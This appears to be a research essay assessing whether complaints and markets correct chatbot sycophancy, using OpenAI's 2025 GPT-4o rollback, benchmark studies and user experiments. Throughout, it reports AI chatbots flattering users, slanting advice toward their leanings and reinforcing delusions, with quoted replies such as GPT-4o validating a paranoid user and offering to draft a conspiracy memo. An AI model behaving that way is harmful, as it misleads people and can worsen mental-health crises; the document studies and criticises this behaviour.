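| Question | If correction worked | If only visible sycophancy gets corrected | If the market favoured the flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sycophancy remained after the rollback? | Little, and less as the new checks took effect | Less praise, but much the same slant in the advice | As much as the company could keep without public ridicule |
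| Do users detect sycophancy, and do they reject it? | They usually do both | They reject what they detect but miss a good deal | Many enjoy it, even when they detect it |
| What happens when a less flattering model displeases customers? | Few object for long, because the advice is better | They object to the missing praise, and subtler ways of pleasing them can replace it | They complain or leave, and the company gives way |
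| What caused later improvement? | Complaints, cancellations or competition | Customers' complaints for overt flattery, and outside testing for the rest | Courts, regulators or the company's own standards |

A fall in praise after the rollback would not answer the first question, because it is consistent with all three readings. Researchers would have to measure the content of the advice as well as its tone. The second question is easy to mistake for a single question, but it has two parts, because a person can recognise flattery and still return for more of it.

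The April 2025 episode showed how OpenAI responded to complaints about too much flattery, but not how a company would respond to complaints about too little. Even if a company made its chatbot more flattering after such complaints, it might only be restoring a friendly tone that people missed.

The cause of any later improvement will be the hardest thing to establish. If a company reduced sycophancy after both a lawsuit and a wave of cancelled subscriptions, the dates alone could not show which led to the change. Internal records of why the company acted would be much better evidence.

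## What sycophancy remained after the rollback

Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o sycophantic. If he was right, GG, the version that OpenAI restored in late April 2025, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG for its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI told users on 29 April that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior". That may well be true, since it only means more balanced than the withdrawn update. A chatbot that endorsed 40 per cent of bad plans would be more balanced than one that endorsed 60 per cent, but it would still mislead many people. OpenAI gave no figures for either version. It also said it was testing new fixes, so it evidently did not think the rollback had solved the whole problem.

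OpenAI's two accounts are unclear about whether the new system prompt stayed in place once GG was back. If it did, ChatGPT may also have behaved differently under GG in May than in early April.

### Signs of sycophancy before the April update

The strange emails to Altman and other leaders arrived in March, a month before OpenAI released HH. Kwon described what they revealed as "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". Some of the emails may have concerned a version older than GG, which OpenAI didn't release until late March. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI over his death, also began discussing suicide with ChatGPT that March.

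Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a series of updates in early 2025 that increased usage and made ChatGPT act like a friend and confidant. When users began complaining in April, Fortune also attributed the flattery to a series of updates. GPT-4o may therefore have become more sycophantic over several updates, with HH being the one that made people laugh.

The emails are weak evidence of how large the earlier steps were. Nobody has published them or said how many there were, and odd emails would become more common as the number of users grew, even if the chatbot stayed the same.

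Some sources describe the earlier versions more favourably. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of AI failures written up like medical cases, classes GPT-4o before the update as "not pathologically sycophantic", but for this case it relies on OpenAI's public statements, not on tests. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who remembered "the April release" of GPT-4o as objective, though it is unclear which version that user meant.

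### Spot checks after the rollback

After the rollback, CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought the reporter Anna Stewart was a god. ChatGPT offered to explore the idea metaphorically, then said there was no evidence that any human is a deity. A few days earlier, according to Fortune, GPT-4o had enthusiastically encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". This looks like an improvement, but the prompts were different, and a model could pass such an easy test and still give slanted advice.

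Tangermann's *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You’re Quitting Your Job* describes a Reddit user who, later in May, tried something closer to the candle-maker's question. He told ChatGPT he would leave his job to find jars that fit people's spare lids. ChatGPT told him not to, and when he claimed to have emailed his resignation, it urged him to ask for the job back.

Tangermann then tried two ideas of his own. ChatGPT warned that a scheme for mailing coins to a central office could cost more in postage than the coins were worth. But it called a service for peeling other people's oranges "such a quirky and fun idea!", and when he said he had quit his job to pursue it, ChatGPT replied, "Wow, you went all in — respect!" He does not report trying either idea more than once. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so two attempts can show that ChatGPT still sometimes flattered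 people but not how often.

Adler published his own tests on 8 May, nine days after the rollback. He concluded that ChatGPT's sycophancy problems were "far from fixed" and that OpenAI might even have "over-corrected". A model can have both faults. In a hypothetical test, a user endorses 100 true statements and 100 false ones, and the model wrongly accepts 30 of the false ones and wrongly rejects 30 of the true ones. It agrees with the user half the time, as a perfectly accurate model would, even though it is sycophantic in some answers and needlessly contrary in others.

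A model can also improve on one kind of sycophancy and not on another. Syco-bench, a public test, measures four kinds separately:

- how often a model sides with the user against a friend in an argument
- how far it shifts its position towards the user's
- how much it favours an idea because the user claims it
- how readily it goes along with delusions

Across the models tested, scores on the four parts were only weakly related, so a model that no longer agreed that a reporter was a god might still have favoured the candle-maker's plan because it was his.

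### The missing snapshots

The obvious test would be to give the same prompts to GG, HH and the version before GG. Through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets developers' programs send requests directly to its models, the company offers snapshots of some versions, which are copies meant to stay fixed. But the last dated snapshot of GPT-4o is from November 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), so benchmarks run on dated snapshots test models at least four months older than GG.

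Developers could also use chatgpt-4o-latest, which was supposed to match the version ChatGPT was using at the time. OpenAI removed it in February 2026. Outsiders have no snapshot of GG or HH, so they can no longer run the comparison.

Even a dated snapshot may not be a reliable record. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment, unrelated to sycophancy, that used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o as an evaluator. The effect under study appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 but in none of the June runs, which used the same protocol and the same named snapshot. The researchers thought an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation, though this is a single case.

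### GPT-4o in longer conversations

The best measurements of GPT-4o after the rollback come from several months later and concern delusions, not everyday advice. In August 2025 the AI researcher Sam Paech released Spiral-Bench, which runs 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily led person, and GPT-5 grades the tested model's replies. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes GPT-4o as a "glazer" and quotes it telling the simulated user "You're not paranoid. You're awake." Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had a lower safety score than GPT-4o.

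Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked whether tests through the API reflect what people see in ChatGPT. In October 2025 they took 14 of Paech's opening prompts and used each to start two 20-turn conversations, one with GPT-4o in ChatGPT and one with chatgpt-4o-latest through the API. One prompt came from a simulated user who had slept two hours and believed the lifts in his building were responding to his thoughts.

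Two research assistants marked instances of several behaviours in each reply and rated each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). The scores below are the average total per reply, so they can exceed 3 because a reply can contain several instances.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-4o through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Overt praise or sycophancy | 1.66 | 1.98 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 6.59 |
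| Raising the emotional or narrative stakes | 1.73 | 3.01 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.81 | 0.02 |

Through the API, GPT-4o reinforced delusions nearly twice as strongly as it did in ChatGPT, and it almost never referred the user to help. A benchmark that used only the API would have made ChatGPT look considerably worse than it was. One possible reason for the difference is that some of the ChatGPT replies came from GPT-5, since OpenAI had by then announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it did this for API requests. If it did so in ChatGPT, GPT-4o by itself would have scored worse there.

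Even in ChatGPT, GPT-4o scored higher for reinforcing delusions than for praise. In a conversation about vaccine conspiracies, it told the simulated user "You're not imagining a conspiracy" and offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vials. Its praise in that conversation probably did less harm than its help with a false story.

Short checks such as CNN's would have missed some of this behaviour. GPT-4o referred users to help most often at the fourth turn and less often after that. One research assistant noted that the model had calmed the user and recommended professional help in the first five turns, then "started to escalate rapidly" after about the seventh.

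The scores are rough. The two assistants often disagreed about individual replies, and their sycophancy scores had a correlation of only 0.21, although averaging over 280 replies reduces the effect of chance. Kimi K2 was also told to let itself be led into delusional thinking, which most users would not set out to do. Above all, the researchers tested whatever version of GPT-4o OpenAI was running in October, which may have differed from GG.

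*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that, when asked for ordinary advice, every model tested gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, so the problem was not unique to GPT-4o. Some of this support may have been justified, since a good plan deserves more arguments for it than against it.

### Counting the people harmed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote in November 2025 that The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. News reporting tends to find serious and well-documented cases.

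The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had compiled roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026. Most involved GPT-4o, according to The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal. People who contact a support group already suspect that a chatbot was involved. The group's count also includes other companies' chatbots, and some of its cases may overlap with the Times's.

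Neither count can establish that ChatGPT caused a crisis. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and some would have become psychotic that year whatever it said. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations held after the release of GPT-5 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people. That figure also includes people who would have been ill anyway, but it shows that reporters and support groups would have found few of the possible cases. In spring 2025, when GG was the default, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

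The counts don't assign cases to versions of GPT-4o either, though HH is unlikely to account for most of them. HH was in use for about five of the roughly 130 days between GG's release in late March and GPT-5's in August, and GPT-4o was the default throughout that period. If the Times's 50 cases had begun at an even rate over those days, about two would have begun under HH. If HH had been five times as likely as the other versions to set off a crisis on any given day, about eight would have.

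Those figures assume that each case has a clear starting date, which may not be realistic because some people talked to ChatGPT for weeks or months. Someone who became convinced of a delusion in early April could have used GG, then HH, then GG again, and it might be impossible to tell which version did the most harm.

### What a flattering GG does and does not imply

After the rollback, people mocked ChatGPT less, but hundreds of millions kept using a sycophantic version. GG could be evidence that complaints remove only visible sycophancy, though it may not be proof.

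But a rollback restores all of the older version's behaviour, including behaviour that no one had complained about. Suppose the withdrawn version, HH, gave unearned praise in 50 per cent of its answers and slanted advice in 60 per cent, while the older version, GG, did so in 20 and 40 per cent. Returning to GG would reduce both, even though users had not noticed the slant. If GG had slanted its advice in 70 per cent of answers, the same complaints would have led to worse advice. The sycophancy that remained after the rollback depended on how OpenAI had trained the model in March, so it is weak evidence of which defects complaints can correct.

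People remarked on GG's flattery before HH came out, so it is also a poor example of sycophancy that nobody noticed. Customers complained, but the complaints did not hurt the business enough to outweigh its gains elsewhere.

If the pessimistic reading is right, OpenAI would have kept as much flattery as it could without public ridicule, and the result would look much like this one. The reported motive fits that reading less well. OpenAI was restoring a finished model, GG, so it could not keep GG's other abilities without its flattery.

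OpenAI's behaviour over the next few months is more informative, because by then it had time to train a better model. If the hopeful reading is right, sycophancy should have fallen as the new checks took effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not describe a less validating default model until GPT-5 in August. This is some evidence against the hopeful reading, but three months is not long to build and test a replacement, and OpenAI may have made smaller improvements to GPT-4o before then.

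### What dated transcripts could settle

Outsiders can no longer run GG, but old conversations still exist on OpenAI's servers and in some users' records. Researchers could sort them into four periods: before GG's release in late March, GG until 24 April, HH, and GG after the rollback. They could then select requests for advice on similar plans and, without revealing the dates, ask experts whether each answer left out the main objection.

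Comparing the first two periods would test Altman's claim that the March update increased sycophancy. Comparing GG before and after HH would help show whether the new system prompt made a difference, provided OpenAI kept the prompt and made no other changes. Researchers could also measure praise and slanted advice separately, to see whether one fell without the other.

The study would not have to be very large. If one version left out the main objection in 40 per cent of answers and another in 50 per cent, researchers would need a little under 400 conversations from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But the sample would have to be random, and only OpenAI can draw one. The transcripts people post online are mostly funny or alarming, and those from lawsuits come from the worst cases.

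## Whether users notice sycophancy and whether they reject it

People who kept using ChatGPT after the rollback may not have noticed its sycophancy, or may have noticed and not minded. Transcripts cannot settle this, because they record what ChatGPT wrote but not what the reader thought. Researchers can help answer the question by building a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, assigning people to them at random, and asking what they noticed and which one they would use again.

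Several groups have tested whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots, with seemingly contradictory results. In some experiments people preferred the sycophantic chatbot, and in others they slightly preferred the alternative. Differences in what the researchers compared explain much of the contradiction.

### Noticing when asked and noticing unprompted

People recognise sycophancy easily when someone asks them to look for it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated chatbots designed to be either highly or only slightly sycophantic. The average ratings were 2.32 standard deviations apart. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a slightly sycophantic one about 95% of the time.

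In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had a language model write five kinds of reply, from critical to effusive, to people describing a conflict at work or in private life. About 1,000 participants rated replies on six statements, such as "This AI assistant is just telling me what I wanted to hear." Their ratings followed the intended order.

But a questionnaire like this tells people what to look for, and ordinary users don't get one. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, didn't ask participants about sycophancy until the end of the study. They gave 24 students two faulty programs for training a predictive model, each with four planted mistakes, and a different chatbot to help with each program. When a student expressed a mistaken belief about the problem, one chatbot agreed with it and the other corrected it.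 Otherwise, the two behaved alike. Neither was noticeably more flattering than the other.

The students did significantly worse with the agreeing chatbot. When they expressed a mistaken belief, they relied too much on unhelpful advice in 47.4 per cent of exchanges with that chatbot, compared with 3 per cent with the correcting one. Yet they rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 17 of the 24 (71 per cent) said they had noticed no difference.

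With so few students, the true share who would notice could be from about 15 to 49 per cent, and the equal ratings could hide a moderate preference. The correcting chatbot was also better than most real ones, because a second model with access to the solutions identified the wrong beliefs for it. Still, most of the students missed the difference even though, unlike most users, they had just used both chatbots and could check how well their program performed after each change.

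*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes how Reddit users noticed sycophancy. Some were put off by superlatives. Others compared ChatGPT's answers with what they already knew, with books and search results, or with answers from other chatbots and earlier versions of ChatGPT. Some pretended to be a second person and asked again. Noticing superlatives is the only one of these methods that takes no extra knowledge or effort, and it works only on overt flattery. Because people who discuss sycophancy on Reddit have already noticed it, their posts cannot be used to estimate how many others did not.

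### Compliments as a warning sign

Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested agreement with and without flattery on 224 participants, using four versions of a chatbot. Each version either complimented the user or stayed neutral, and either moved towards the user's position or kept its own. People found the complimentary chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it moved towards their position, while the same change had the opposite effect for the neutral chatbot.

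When the chatbot shifted its position toward the user's, people therefore trusted it less if it also complimented them and more if it didn't. Compliments may have made people suspicious about why the chatbot was agreeing with them. The experiment had only about 56 people per version, so it should be repeated with more. But if the result holds, a company that trained its chatbot to stop complimenting users but keep agreeing with them would make it more trusted without making it more honest. Adler had warned of a similar outcome.

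### An experiment with 30 decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann describe a much broader experiment. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. Some decisions had a right answer, such as estimating a tax bill, while others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

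Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions on their own and others after talking for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and their hidden instructions differed by a single sentence, which told the sycophantic one to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

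People leaned both ways on every task, so Conlon and Schwardmann could separate sycophancy from justified support by checking whether a chatbot raised the same argument more often with users who already leaned that way. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely. Arguments on the user's side made up 62 per cent of all those the ordinary chatbot raised and 77 per cent of those the more sycophantic one raised.

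After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been on a scale from 1 to 5, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. The researchers acted on that choice for a random 1 per cent of people, so everyone had some reason to answer honestly. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. On average, they chose the same chatbot again 65 per cent of the time, and the rate was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic chatbot than for the other.

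These results count against the idea that customers always want more flattery, but the differences are tiny. The 1.5-point loss could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a loss of about 3 points to no loss. Participants cared more about which model they got, and chose GPT-5.2 again 5.6 points more often than GPT-4o. On these figures, a company could make its chatbot much more sycophantic and more than offset the loss with one ordinary upgrade.

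The ordinary chatbot also helped people, which gave them a good reason to put up with it. When participants decided alone, those who had leaned opposite ways ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was about 0.81. The chatbot took the user's side too often, but it apparently still mentioned enough that people had overlooked to draw them away from their first inclination. It also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the effect on decisions, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

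The more sycophantic chatbot provided almost none of this benefit, leaving the two groups about 1.00 standard deviations apart. But it made people more confident that they had chosen well than the ordinary chatbot did. Customers who judge advice by how sure they feel afterwards would therefore tend to pick the worse adviser. Participants did rate the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful, though, which suggests that some of them sensed a problem.

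### Why flattery mattered least

Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy in three ways: the share of arguments on the user's side, how far the chatbot agreed with the user, and how much it flattered them. The share of supporting arguments best predicted a conversation's effect on people's decisions, and flattery predicted it least. The larger the share of supporting arguments, the less the conversation drew people away from their first leaning.

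A company that responds to mockery by removing the compliments may be removing the part of sycophancy that influences decisions least, along with the clue that makes people suspicious. ChatGPT is more likely to persuade the candle-maker to resign by giving him five good reasons than by calling him visionary.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment because the added sentence made the chatbot more one-sided and agreeable as well as more flattering, and the experiment never varied flattery alone. Flattery may also be harder to rate consistently than arguments are to count, and a measure with more error predicts less well.

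Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied tone separately from content in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dispute where most Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Each person then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, in either a warm, human style or a neutral, mechanical one. People who read an endorsement felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends. The style had no significant effect on either. This is further evidence that the content of an answer can mislead people whatever its tone, although warmth is not the same as flattery.

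### What people want in a personal conflict

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, and the other disapproved of them. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to the other, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

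Across the experiments, people also rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to return to the same source with similar questions. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest" even when it had only repeated their own view, so they seem to have mistaken agreement for good judgement.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their experiments do not fully support this, because they compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that told people they had behaved badly. Some people may have disliked being criticised without particularly liking sycophancy. The experiments included no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

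*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a test in which 500 people each described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and one challenged them. Asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the affirming chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. The margin of error is about 4 points, so this was only just a majority, and nearly half preferred one of the other two.

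Those who chose the affirming chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the affirming chatbot was rated higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising people's strengths, but not for practical help. Many people apparently knew what they were getting, and the affirming chatbot is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to feel understood. But in a longer experiment by the same researchers, its users said they were more likely to act on its advice, so what they chose for comfort may also have affected their decisions.

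In these tests, the researchers ran the neutral chatbot's replies through a second model that removed any remaining words of approval. This probably made the neutral chatbot less warm than any commercial one, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer a sycophantic chatbot to a friendly, honest one.

### More sycophancy or any at all

Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with an even more sycophantic one, while the experiments on personal conflicts compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that gave people little or no affirmation. Both sets of results make sense if people like some sycophancy but don't want more.

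In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In a separate test, the researchers repeatedly challenged the four versions on factual questions. The accuracy-first version still had the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version without special instructions, 44.7 per cent for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one.

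People rated the accurate version below the ordinary one on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, even though the strongly sycophantic version gave way on almost everything. With about 50 people per version, the researchers could have missed small differences. People may also have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its independence, although it was instructed to be respectful.

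Yu and Rau found the same pattern with their five levels of reply. Trust in the AI and its perceived competence rose as the replies became more supportive, then fell when the support became excessive.

| Subject | Less sycophantic version | More sycophantic version | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 varied decisions | Ordinary chatbot | Told to build the user's confidence | The ordinary one, very slightly |
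| Policy questions | Ordinary chatbot | Told to agree and validate | No clear preference |
| Policy questions | Told to put accuracy first | Ordinary chatbot | The ordinary one |
| The user's own past conflict | Disapproved of the user's actions | Endorsed the user's actions | The endorsing one |
| A personal problem | Neutral or challenging | Affirmed the user's views | The affirming one, by a small majority |

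If people have a preferred level of sycophancy, competition would push chatbots towards it. Suppose customers are happiest when 65 per cent of a chatbot's arguments support them. A company would then gain by making an 80 per cent chatbot more balanced or a 50 per cent chatbot less balanced. The market would prevent the most extreme sycophancy but also make fully balanced advice unprofitable.

This also makes it more likely that users in OpenAI's trial liked HH for its other improvements, since HH added flattery to a version that was already sycophantic.

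The subject of the conversation probably matters too. People who want to know their tax bill gain little from agreement, but people who have quarrelled with a sister may want sympathy as much as advice. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) supports the claim about factual questions. In its experiment, 100 people worked on a task with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot went along with false claims relied on it only 58 per cent of the time, and trusted it less at the end than at the start. However, none of these researchers tested the same chatbots on both kinds of conversation, so it is hard to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of what they compared.

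Most of the experiments were also short and, like OpenAI's trial, recorded only early reactions. The longer experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, most of whom held up to 12 conversations with one chatbot. The feeling of being understood grew faster among people with the affirming chatbot than among those with the neutral one. People with the affirming chatbot also consistently rated their conversations as more helpful and were no less likely to finish the study, though payment gave everyone a reason to stay.

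After three weeks, people who used the affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their conversations with other people than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they were unlikely to blame the chatbot. A man who finds his friends less understanding than he used to has no obvious reason to cancel his ChatGPT subscription. The period was also too short for slower harms, such as the failure of a candle business, to appear.

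### What happens when users know

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning puts people off a sycophantic chatbot. In the study, 2,610 people used the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o to discuss a real conflict. One group saw no notice, a second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw that warning with an added line about harm to relationships and well-being.

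Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust, their belief that the chatbot was objective, and how likely they said they were to use it again. The effects ranged from 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. If half of the people without a warning would come back, a drop of 0.15 standard deviations would reduce that to about 44 per cent among those who were warned.

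Information can slightly reduce demand for a sycophantic chatbot, but it did even less to protect the people who used one. The warnings had no significant effect on how right people felt about their conflict or how willing they were to repair it, although the data don't rule out an effect of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. People who were warned also felt just as understood as those who weren't. Similarly, in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants who named flattery or sycophancy among the drawbacks of AI were influenced about as much as everyone else.

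The banners were a mild test because they contained only a general warning that the chatbot might agree when it shouldn't, and did not identify anything missing from a particular answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that readers may assume such a warning applies to other people. A customer who learned exactly what the chatbot had left out of its answer to him might react more strongly.

### Whether chatbots are becoming more sycophantic

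If customers kept rewarding companies for more sycophancy, newer models should be more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending 60 opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. There were two messages for each of the 30 tasks, one leaning each way, and they counted the arguments in each first reply.

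All 54 models favoured the user's side to some extent, but about 65 per cent were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the chatbot with the added sentence. The earliest models were somewhat more balanced than later ones, but the researchers found only a slight rise in sycophancy since 2024, which could easily be chance (p = 0.136). Even if the trend is real, models would take about ten years to match the chatbot with the added sentence.

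This is evidence against a race to flatter users, though the survey has gaps. The researchers tested most of the models with instructions they wrote themselves, not the ones companies use in their apps. A first reply also cannot show how a model behaves in a long conversation. Because the survey dates each model by its release, it could easily miss a later update such as HH.

Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the results are consistent with companies having already found the level of sycophancy that users prefer. If so, the flat trend is not very reassuring, because sycophancy would have stopped growing at a level that satisfied users, who would give companies no reason to reduce it.

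### What this means for the three readings

People notice and reject sycophancy less often than the hopeful reading implies. They notice overt flattery, but most of Bo and colleagues' students didn't notice sycophancy when it took the form of plain agreement, and many of Cheng and colleagues' participants mistook it for objectivity. People are somewhat reluctant to accept more sycophancy than they already get. That may help stop chatbots from becoming ever more flattering, but it gives a company little reason to make an ordinary chatbot less sycophantic.

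This evidence most strengthens the claim that only visible sycophancy gets corrected. In Sun's experiment, compliments reduced trust, whereas agreement in a neutral tone increased it. The part of sycophancy that best predicted its effect on decisions was the hardest to see. But the claim also assumes that people reject the sycophancy they detect, and the evidence for that is modest so far. The chatbot kept most of its appeal when Ibrahim and colleagues told people about its sycophancy.

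The evidence supports the pessimistic reading for personal advice, where people chose an affirming chatbot without claiming that its advice was more useful. It counts against that reading as a general claim about customers, since making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic did not make people like it more. The people studied were not spending their own money on a chatbot, and they mostly said what they would do rather than actually doing it.

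### An experiment on visibility

A better test would change how visible the sycophancy is while keeping the amount the same. Adding compliments to some answers would not work, because that would also add sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues' design is a good starting point, since everyone used the same chatbot and only the banner changed, but the experiment needs a stronger way of showing people the sycophancy.

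One way would be to show them the answer the chatbot gives to someone who leans the other way. The candle-maker would read why he should leave his job, then see the same chatbot explain to a woman with identical sales why she should keep hers. He could see the problem without knowing anything about business. The Reddit users who posed as a second person already did a version of this.

Researchers could assign people to a chatbot that slants its advice or to one that gives balanced advice. Within each group, some people would see no notice, some a general warning and some the opposite answer. The balanced chatbot would show whether the notices also make people distrust good advice. Participants would use their chatbot for real but low-stakes decisions over several months, and could switch chatbots each week. The researchers would wait until the end to ask whether participants had noticed a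 slant, so that the question did not give it away.

If customers can correct sycophancy unaided, many should leave the slanted chatbot even without a notice. If they correct only what they can see, they should keep the slanted chatbot about as often as the balanced one until they see the opposite answers, and then leave. If they want a chatbot that agrees with them, most should stay even after seeing those answers.

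Suppose 65 per cent of people would normally keep their chatbot, and seeing the opposite answers lowers this by 10 points for the slanted chatbot but not at all for the balanced one. Researchers would need about 730 people in each of the six groups, about 4,400 in total, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. OpenAI could run the same experiment on a tiny fraction of its users and count cancelled subscriptions instead of asking people what they intend to do.

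## What happened when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model

In August 2025 OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI wasn't running an experiment, but it took a flattering chatbot away from its customers, whereas researchers running experiments can only ask people which chatbot they would keep. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and more willing to push back against delusions. When Kirgis and colleagues compared the two models in ChatGPT, GPT-4o scored about three times as high for sycophancy and other harmful behaviour, although GPT-5 was still sycophantic.

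Within hours of the replacement, thousands of people were posting petitions and testimonials in protest, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, according to Lai (2026) in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) lists "cold", "robotic" and "soulless" among the words people used for GPT-4o's successors.

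Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers alongside GPT-5. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as developing creative ideas to the new model, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

### The same pressure in the opposite direction

In both April and August, people complained publicly, journalists reported it, and OpenAI changed course within days. But the April complaints were about too much flattery, while the August ones favoured the more sycophantic of two models. Neither group was a fair sample of ChatGPT's users, so anyone who counts the jokes about HH as customers correcting a product should also count #Keep4o as customer pressure, rather than dismiss it as a noisy minority.

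OpenAI conceded less the second time. In April it removed HH for everyone, but in August it kept GPT-5 as the default and let only paying subscribers go back to GPT-4o.

That difference suggests a commercial motive more clearly than anything OpenAI did in April, because subscribers can cancel and free users pay nothing. It could also have more ordinary explanations, since offering two models to everybody would probably have cost more and subscribers felt they had already bought the right to choose. One subscriber wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel."

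### What the protesters said they had lost

These customers may not have been asking for sycophancy. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and OpenAI switched models without giving people time to prepare. Customers may have missed a friendly tone, a familiar tool or the ability to choose their model.

To find out what they missed, Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, collected public English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts. Two researchers read them all, agreed on ten categories and marked which ones applied to each post. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and about 6 per cent did both. Nearly 59 per cent fitted none of the ten categories.

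The posts came from only 381 accounts, which averaged almost four posts each. People who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use a hashtag that called for GPT-4o's return. Lai also warns that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. The percentages therefore describe the protesters' posts and don't measure how many ChatGPT users felt the same way.

Some posts clearly weren't about flattery. A person with a creative business called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow". Another user wrote that both GPT-4o and o3 had been much more creative than GPT-5. Since o3 was not the model people had mocked for flattery in April, that user was probably missing something else.

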